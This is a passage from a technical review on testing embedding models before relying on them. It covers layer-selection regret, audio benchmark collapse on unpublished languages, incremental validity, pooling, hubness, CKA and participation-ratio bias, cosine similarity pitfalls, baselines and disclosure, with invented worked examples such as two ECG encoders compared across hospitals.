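This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The main statistic, distance correlation, detects any kind of relationship, even one where the layer that performs best on the task has a middling representation score, so users can't tell from a high value which layer to choose. Ordinary rank correlations also showed associations. But adjacent layers have similar embeddings, so the layers of one model are far from independent observations, and any two quantities that change smoothly with depth are likely to correlate.

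*LAYERSCOPE* (Arcos-Holzinger, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) measures how much performance is lost when a score is used to choose a layer. It applies several scores to every layer of seven video and multimodal models and calculates the regret, which is the best layer's result minus that of the layer chosen by the score. The table gives the average regret over 21 combinations of model and task. The tasks are to classify or cluster videos of people cooking breakfast or performing various actions.

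| Rule for choosing the layer | Mean regret (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Highest RankMe | 1.43 |
| Always the last layer | 2.49 |
| Effective rank after rescaling each coordinate | 3.99 |
| Lowest local dimension | 4.47 |
| Highest local dimension | 9.97 |

Only RankMe did better than always taking the last layer, by just about one point. Its regret was lower in 8 of the 21 cases, equal in 9 and higher in 4. Local dimension estimates how many directions the embeddings vary in around a typical point. It correlates positively with performance in some cases and negatively in others, so a user without labels couldn't know whether to look for a high or a low value. For the model LCO-Embedding-Omni, the correlation was 0.94 on classifying the breakfast videos and −0.66 on clustering the action videos.

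As in the vision models, the best layer depended on training. The two models built to produce embeddings for search, LCO-Embedding-Omni and Qwen3-VL-Embedding, performed best in or near the last layer. Gemma 4, which generates text, improved by 17 points on one clustering task when the researchers used layer 13 instead of the last.

A measure that correlates strongly with performance can also lead to a very poor choice of layers. For searching videos by text, Arcos-Holzinger and colleagues paired every text layer with every video layer and measured the distance between the cloud of text embeddings and the cloud of video embeddings. Search tended to be better when the clouds were closer, with median correlations of −0.69 and −0.77 on two datasets. But on a search score that runs from 0 to 1, the pair with the closest clouds scored 0.30 below the best pair on average, while the models' default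 output scored 0.01 below it.

The distance between clouds does not depend on which text belongs to which video. Suppose a cat caption is at (1, 0) and a dog caption is at (0, 1), while the cat video is at (0, 1) and the dog video is at (1, 0). The two clouds coincide exactly, so their distance is zero, but every search returns the wrong video. Layers with this kind of fault may be rare enough to leave the correlation high, but choosing the layer with the smallest distance makes picking one of them more likely.

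A measure that ranks models well isn't necessarily useful for other purposes. Jiang and colleagues used their measures to choose which layers to remove from a model to make it faster. The family of measures that had ranked models best gave worse results than random removal, except when the fewest layers were removed. With 20% of the eligible layers removed, performance fell by 21% on average, compared with 12% for random removal. The measure of similarity to the last layer, which had been the weakest of the three at ranking models, did best here, with a fall of 6%.

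### Warning of failure

A representation score can serve as a warning only if it responds to changes that will hurt performance. *VocSim* (Basha, Zai and colleagues, 2025) tested audio encoders on 125,382 clips from 19 collections of speech, animal calls and other sounds. Four of the collections contain unpublished field recordings in Shipibo-Conibo and Chintang, two languages with few speakers, so no encoder could have trained on them.

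They used two scores. One is the share of clips whose nearest neighbour has the same content, such as the same word. The other, the global separation rate, compares a clip's average distance to its own class with its distance to the nearest clip of any other class. Both require labels. These are the results for Whisper, the best encoder overall, and for a plain spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time that involves no training.

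| | Public collections | Unpublished languages |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, nearest neighbour correct | 66.8% | 11.5% |
| Whisper, global separation rate | 41.7% | 39.4% |
| Spectrogram, nearest neighbour correct | 57.7% | 3.5% |

Someone who relied on the global separation rate would have missed the collapse, because the rate does not account for chance. When Basha and colleagues shuffled the labels, they found that chance alone gives a rate of 24.9% on the public collections and 33.7% on the unpublished ones. Whisper's lead over chance had therefore shrunk from 16.9 points to 5.8.

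They conclude that the encoders handle unfamiliar languages badly. That is plausible, but the spectrogram is not trained on any language, and its result dropped sharply too. The field recordings must therefore also be harder in other ways, perhaps because of the speakers or word choice. The public average also includes animal calls, which are easier. On public speech alone, Whisper scored 46.5%.

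Basha and colleagues also claim that VocSim predicts results on other benchmarks. They base this on a linear probe on Whisper's embeddings, which matched or beat the best published result on five of seven tasks from HEAR, an older audio benchmark. They ran only one other encoder, CLAP, on the same tasks, and two encoders are too few to establish a correlation. VocSim's own results don't fit the claim very well either. CLAP scored far higher than Whisper on VocSim's environmental sounds (95.7% against 75.9%), yet Whisper matched or beat CLAP on all seven HEAR tasks, including one on gunshot sounds.

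Scores can also indicate which mistakes to expect. Rissom and colleagues calculated label agreement separately for each of ten locations in the cell. Across the locations, it had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of proteins a classifier labelled correctly. (They also report a perfect correlation for another task, but it has only three classes, and three items fall in the right order by chance one time in six.) For nine of the ten locations, the wrong class the classifier chose most often was also the most common other class among the proteins' neighbours. Proteins from the cytoplasm, for example, lay close to those from the nucleus and the mitochondria. A biologist could use this to decide where to collect more data, although a trained classifier's errors would provide the same information.

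### Does a score improve on accuracy?

A better test of a warning is whether the score improves a prediction that already uses accuracy. Psychologists, who have the same problem with aptitude tests, call this incremental validity. Here is an invented example with four encoders and two representation scores, P and M:

| Encoder | Accuracy on the benchmark | P | M | Accuracy at a new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
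| A | 80 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 70 |
| C | 90 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 72 |
| D | 90 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 78 |

P has a correlation of 0.77 with accuracy at the new hospital, and M has one of 0.62, so P looks like the better score. The test begins with the best prediction from benchmark accuracy alone:

new accuracy = benchmark accuracy − 15

This predicts 65 for A and B and 75 for C and D. It is wrong by 5 points for the first two and by 3 for the others, and explains 60% of the variance. Adding P to the regression changes nothing, because P only repeats which encoders scored 90 on the benchmark. Adding M gives

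new accuracy = benchmark accuracy + 20 × M − 25

which predicts 61, 69, 71 and 79. Every prediction is now within a point, and the regression explains 98% of the variance. P is a substitute for accuracy, and M is a useful addition to it, although P has the higher correlation.

With real data, adding any predictor to a regression improves the fit, even if the predictor is a column of random numbers. On average, the random column would remove half of the remaining squared error in a regression on four encoders, and about 4% in one on 25. Researchers should therefore fit the regression on some encoders and test it on others, preferably from different families, because two versions of one model are hardly independent.

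Almost none of the studies have tested whether a representation score adds to what ordinary accuracy already predicts. For neighbour overlap, the layer measures, LAYERSCOPE and EmmaEmb, the outcome is the task result itself, so there is no separate accuracy figure for the score to add to. The work on tissue images comes closer, because CRoMa predicted losses from an engineered shortcut. But the published comparison is with an older robustness score, and doesn't show whether adding CRoMa improves predictions based on ordinary accuracy. Chung and Kim ran the right kind of test by controlling for ImageNet accuracy in their caption experiment with the effective rank of the Jacobian, but they didn't test the prediction on new models.

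In the largest relevant experiment, ordinary performance was mostly a better predictor than a representation score. For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues trained 108 small language models that differed in size, amount of data and training settings. They measured the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix, the table of weights that turns the last layer's embedding into a prediction of the next word. The best models often had a high effective rank, but so did many poor ones. A model's loss (its prediction error) on familiar text predicted its loss on unfamiliar text better than effective rank did.

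Kulkarni and colleagues also traced the link between effective rank and performance to training settings. Larger batches of training examples raise effective rank and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowers it, whether or not the model gets better. Measurements of the last layer's embeddings hardly varied between training settings and didn't account for the differences in performance either. When the researchers trained the models further on computer code, neither effective rank nor the original loss reliably predicted how well the models would do.

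One of their results does suggest that effective rank can reveal a problem that accuracy would not. Developers often round a finished model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, had a good loss but an extremely low effective rank before rounding, and they got much worse afterward. The relationship between low effective rank and this decline was clearest for models with 4 million parameters and inconsistent for those with 75 million, so it may not apply to the far larger models that people use.

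## How should an embedding model be tested before it is relied on?

Researchers have rarely checked whether a representation score adds anything to accuracy, so nobody should choose an encoder by such a score alone. A few tests can still help with a particular decision if the user settles most of the details before seeing any results. A sensible order is:

1. State what the embeddings are for and which change in the data is most worrying. A search system needs good neighbours, while a trained classifier can often manage without them, so the use determines which scores matter. The worrying change, such as a new scanner, determines which sources to compare.
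2. Collect data in which every label occurs at every source. If all the ill patients come from one hospital, no analysis can separate the disease from the hospital.
3. Fix the preprocessing, the layer and the pooling (the rule that combines many lists of numbers into one) in advance, or choose them on separate data. Trying many combinations and reporting the best one raises the score even if the embeddings contain nothing useful.
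4. Keep near-duplicates, such as recordings of one patient or passages of one document, on the same side of every split and out of each other's neighbour lists. Otherwise an encoder that only recognises the patient will seem to recognise the disease.
5. Train one probe for the task and one for the source. A poor task probe usually rules an encoder out, and a good source probe shows that a shortcut is possible.
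6. Add one neighbour comparison, such as CRoMa, to see which signal dominates, and one input-change test, to see how far the worrying change moves the embedding. With ten scores instead of two, some would probably favour the worse encoder by chance.
7. Confirm the choice at a source that played no part in the earlier steps. Grisi and colleagues say that even a good margin can't replace this.

The right definition of a near-duplicate depends on the field. For one protein task, Rissom and colleagues filtered part of their training data so that no protein shared more than 10% of its sequence with a test protein.

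### Layer and pooling

Most encoders produce a list of numbers for each piece of a recording or each word of a text. Suppose an abnormal heartbeat raises one coordinate by 4 in 6 of the 240 pieces of an ECG. Averaging the pieces leaves a rise of 4 × 6 / 240 = 0.1, which ordinary variation could easily hide. Taking the maximum keeps the full 4, but also keeps a spike from a loose electrode. Averaging is therefore safer for properties of the whole recording, such as its rhythm, than for brief events.

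Some tasks need no pooling. Rissom and colleagues averaged the embeddings of a protein's amino acids to predict where in the cell the protein is found, but used each amino acid's own embedding to predict whether that amino acid binds to another molecule.

The best layer also varies between models, so comparing several layers on a validation set is reasonable. But chance inflates the best score from a search, and Gröger and colleagues show that this inflation can grow with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

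If such a search is unavoidable, the shuffled baseline has to include the same search. You et al. apply one shuffle to all of a model's layers. Neighbouring layers are similar, so shuffling each one independently would make the baseline search more varied than the real one.

### Two encoders with equal accuracy

In this invented case, a clinic wants to detect an enlarged left ventricle from ECGs. It has too few labelled recordings to train a classifier, so it will use data from patients at hospitals A and B. Hospital B is a referral centre where most patients are ill. The clinic mainly worries that its ECG machine differs from those at both hospitals.

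The clinic sets aside 50 test patients from each combination of diagnosis and hospital, and trains a linear probe for each encoder on the rest.

| | Training patients | Test patients | Correct, encoder 1 | Correct, encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, hospital B | 350 | 50 | 46 | 48 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 350 | 50 | 46 | 48 |
| Ill, hospital A | 50 | 50 | 39 | 25 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 50 | 50 | 39 | 25 |

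An ordinary test set would have the same mix as the training data, with seven patients from the first two rows for every one from the last two. Both encoders would score 90.25% on that mix, which is (7 × 92% + 78%) / 8 for encoder 1 and (7 × 96% + 50%) / 8 for encoder 2. On the balanced test set, encoder 1 gets 170 of 200 patients right (85%) and encoder 2 gets 146 (73%).

A bootstrap estimates how much this 12-point lead depends on which patients happened to be in the test set. The clinic draws 50 patients at random from each row, putting each one back before the next draw, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the lead, and repeats the draw and the calculation thousands of times. If 36 patients were classified correctly only with encoder 1 and 12 only with encoder 2, the middle 95% of the recalculated leads runs from about 6 to 18 points.

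To calculate the interval, the clinic has to draw patients rather than recordings. If each patient had four recordings and the probe was either right on all four or wrong on all four, drawing from the 800 recordings would give an interval of 9 to 15 points, which is too narrow because the extra recordings add no new patients. Even the correct interval can't show how much the lead would vary at hospitals other than these two.

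The remaining tests give these results:

| | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task probe trained on 50 patients from each row | 84% | 83% |
| Hospital probe | 98% | 99% |
| Median CRoMa | +0.15 | −0.20 |
| Cosine similarity, same patient on both machines | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Cosine similarity, different patients on one machine | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy on 200 patients at the clinic, original training data | 82% | 70% |

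The clinic should choose encoder 1. The hospital probe doesn't help decide between the encoders, because it succeeds on both. The first row shows that encoder 2 represents the disease about as well as encoder 1 does, so its problem is that a probe trained on the unbalanced data learned a shortcut. This happened because changing the machine moves encoder 2's embedding further than changing the patient does, as the margin and the similarities show.

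The balanced accuracy had already pointed to encoder 1, so here the representation tests mostly explain the result. They would matter more if the clinic had too few ill patients from hospital A for a useful accuracy test. The input-change test needs no diagnoses, only patients who agree to be recorded on each machine.

A better score for encoder 2 at the clinic after balanced training would change the choice. If encoder 2 reached 90% there, encoder 1 reached 82% with either training set, and the interval for the difference excluded zero, the clinic should choose encoder 2 and train on balanced data. Encoder 2's negative margin indicates a risk of learning a shortcut, but that shortcut would not help on balanced training data.

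A participation ratio of 60 for encoder 2 and 30 for encoder 1 would not change the choice of encoder, because the ratio would be the same whether the extra directions represented the disease, the machine or noise.

### What a plot can hide

Many papers show embeddings as a two-dimensional map made with UMAP or t-SNE, two methods that try to keep neighbours together. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) tested how well such maps preserve cell data. It compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data, using the Jaccard distance (1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list). The average distance was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to fewer than about 14 shared neighbours out of 30.

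UMAP plots could also change a conclusion about how well cells are mixed. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells, once with each of two correction methods. The methods mixed the cells about equally well in the full space, but on the UMAP plots one seemed to mix them thoroughly and the other hardly at all.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply that exact neighbours and distances are the wrong standard. On three datasets, a cell's neighbours on the map predicted its type with over 90% accuracy, compared with less than 62% on a two-dimensional PCA plot. These neighbours often differ from the cell's neighbours in the original data, but they are usually of the same type as the cell.

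The disagreement is mostly about whether such maps are useful for exploring data. Lause and colleagues think they are, for instance to spot outlying groups, but advise against using them for quantitative analysis. Their results support this advice, because the silhouette score was much higher on the maps than in the original data. Meseguer and colleagues computed the hospital silhouette in their skin-tumour study on a two-dimensional map, so that calculation is worth repeating on the full embeddings.

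### Points that are near everything

In high dimensions, some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while other points are among the neighbours of none. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) found this in every embedding space it examined. DINOv2 on ImageNet photographs was the least affected. The 1% of photographs that appeared most often in lists of five nearest neighbours did so 4.4 times as often as the average photograph, and 10% never appeared. With DINOv3, 20% never appeared.

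Hubs can arise in a round, high-dimensional cloud of points because some points are closer to the centre than others. The directions from the centre to any two random points are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras the squared distance between the points is roughly the sum of their squared distances from the centre. If most points are 10 units from the centre, they are about √(100 + 100) = 14.1 apart. A point only 9 units from the centre is about √(100 + 81) = 13.5 from all of them, so it is a neighbour of many points even though it has nothing special in common with them.

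One mislabelled hub can therefore cause many wrong k-NN predictions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes a similar risk in text search, where a hub passage may be retrieved for many unrelated questions.

Collecting more data doesn't remove hubs. In tests by Salvy and colleagues, scaling every embedding to length 1 helped only partly, lowering the average share of points that were never another point's neighbour from 20% to 12%. The most effective method divides the distance between two points by the geometric mean of their average distances to their own neighbours, and repeats this until those averages are equal.

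For example, suppose a query is 1.0 from a hub and 1.2 from the right match. If the hub is on average 0.5 from its own neighbours and the match is 1.0 from its own, the first round changes the query's distance to the hub to 1.0 / √0.5 = 1.41 and its distance to the match to 1.2 / √1.0 = 1.2, leaving out a factor that is the same for both, so the match is now nearer. A tester should apply this correction only if the finished system will use it too, because otherwise the test measures a different system.

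### Scores that depend on sample size

The participation ratio is too low when there are few inputs. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive an approximate rule for large samples of embeddings with similar lengths. When all of an encoder's coordinates are available, it becomes

1 / measured ratio ≈ 1 / number of inputs + 1 / true ratio

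An encoder with a true ratio of 100 would have a measured ratio of about 67 on 200 recordings. One with a true ratio of 80 would have a measured ratio of about 79 on 10,000 recordings and would wrongly appear to have the wider spread. Testing both on the same 200 recordings gives 67 and 57, which ranks them correctly but shows only half the true gap. Chun and colleagues also provide a corrected estimate, which leaves out the terms that pair an input with itself.

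CKA has the opposite bias, which also favours longer embeddings. Two unrelated encoders with 512 random coordinates each have a CKA of about 0.34 on 1,000 inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation under which this rises to 0.52 if one of the encoders has 4,096 coordinates.

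Murphy and colleagues also compared image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. For one type of recording, shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures left the plain CKA score unchanged. The usual corrected version of CKA fell to zero on the shuffled data.

The correction is worth using, but *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the corrected estimate is still biased when researchers have only a sample of the coordinates. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimate of CKA exists in that setting. They propose a related distance that can be estimated without bias, and recommend bootstrapping over both inputs and coordinates to measure the estimate's error. If the two spaces are nearly identical, the bootstrap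 becomes unreliable and a shuffling test is safer.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Cosine similarity can depend on details of training that have no effect on a model's predictions. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove this for simple linear recommendation models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the user's and item's embeddings.

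Suppose two items have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If we multiply the first number in every item's embedding by 10 and divide the first number in every user's embedding by 10, all the predictions stay the same. But the two items are now at (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine similarity is 99/101, or about 0.98. Both versions are equally good solutions under one common training objective, so neither similarity means much.

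Another objective penalises large user and item embeddings separately. It produces unique similarities, though not necessarily useful ones. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and the experiments use simulated shoppers. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep models, and suggest training with cosine similarity if people will use it to compare the embeddings.

Cosine similarity can also be systematically wrong. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity for High Frequency Words* (2022) that the cosine similarity of BERT embeddings understates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements. A tester could check for this by comparing cosine scores with human ratings separately for common and rare words.

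### Test data the encoder has already seen

An encoder may do well on a public dataset because its developers used that dataset for pretraining. Nine of the 20 pathology encoders that Grisi and colleagues tested had been trained on TCGA slides, but only one was reported to have been trained on Camelyon, which is partly why they used Camelyon as their main benchmark. Some developers disclose only part of their training data, so other encoders may also have been trained on Camelyon.

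Overlap between training and test data doesn't guarantee a high score. Phikon was trained on TCGA and still did poorly on it. The safest test data are recordings that a hospital has never published, or that it made after the encoder's release.

### Baselines

Four baselines guard against reading too much into a score:

- A randomly initialised encoder with the same architecture shows how much of the score requires no training. For ECGs, this was most of the gap between guessing and the best model.
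- PCA on the raw features shows whether a neural network was necessary. On single-cell data, it beat most of the foundation models.
- Shuffled labels show what score to expect by chance.
- A general-purpose encoder, such as DINOv2 for tissue images, shows whether specialised pretraining helped.

The conclusion can depend on how the diagnoses are shuffled. In the clinic's case, shuffling them among all the training and test patients gives a baseline accuracy of 50% on the ordinary mix. Shuffling them only among patients of the same hospital preserves the link between hospital and disease, so a probe can then score 87.5% by predicting that everyone from hospital B is ill and everyone from hospital A is healthy. Both encoders score 90.25%, which is 40.25 points above the first baseline but only 2.75 points above the second.

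Strict baselines eliminated many apparent findings in *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026). An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about the gene embeddings of scGPT and Geneformer, many of them about whether the geometry reveals which genes regulate which. For at least 15 hypotheses, large effects disappeared under stricter controls. One feature raised the AUROC by 0.112 and helped in all six combinations of tissue and data split, but it beat its shuffled baseline in only one of them.

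Genes that are active in the same cells tend to have similar embeddings whether or not one regulates the other. Kendiukhov therefore also shuffled the labels only among gene pairs that were active together to a similar degree. In this test, the advantage of one distance measure over ordinary distance fell from 0.017 to 0.008 and was no longer significant in two of the three tissues.

He then froze all the settings and tested some of the findings on kidney cells, which the AI system had not used. A measure of local curvature improved the AUROC by 0.077, compared with 0.026 before. Evidence for loops in the embedding space was weaker, with significant results in 6 of 12 layers instead of 11 or 12. This was consistent with the earlier controls, where the curvature measure had passed strict tests but the evidence for loops had disappeared in a comparison with randomly rewired networks of neighbouring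 genes.

### What to disclose

Readers need enough detail to repeat a test and to judge how much searching went into the result. Anyone who publishes one should give:

- the model version, preprocessing, layer, pooling and distance measure, and any centring or rescaling of the embeddings
- the number of patients, as well as recordings, for every combination of label and source
- the rule for excluding near-duplicates, and any known overlap with the pretraining data
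- every layer, setting and score that they tried, including those that favoured another encoder
- the baselines, and the unit that the bootstrap resampled
- the result at the held-out source, even if it is poor

The ranking should also stay the same when the test changes slightly. Rissom and colleagues vary the number of neighbours and the distance measure, remove items from the largest class, and randomly change a growing share of the labels. If two encoders swap ranks when 5% of the labels change, the test can't show which is better.

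### Training for the score

Suppose an encoder produces three numbers: one that tracks the disease, one that differs between the machines at hospitals A and B, and one that differs for the machine at hospital C. Encoders that are sensitive to one machine difference are often sensitive to others, so a poor margin on A and B is a useful warning about C. A score like this margin becomes less informative once developers train their models to raise it.

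Suppose a developer trains the encoder to improve its margin on A and B. The easiest way is to shrink the second number. Reducing it from ±5 to ±0.2 raises the margin from −0.92 to +0.92 but leaves the third number as large as before. A classifier later trained on data where most of the ill patients come from hospital C could still learn a shortcut, and the margin on A and B would no longer indicate that risk.

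Training for a score can still produce a better model. Murphy and colleagues describe an experiment that used CKA in training to make image networks resemble recordings from a monkey's visual cortex. The networks also became more robust to deliberately altered images. That robustness is the evidence of improvement, because the training would have raised CKA whether or not the networks got better. A hospital that commissions an encoder should therefore withhold at least one source and one type of test from the developer until the encoder is finished.
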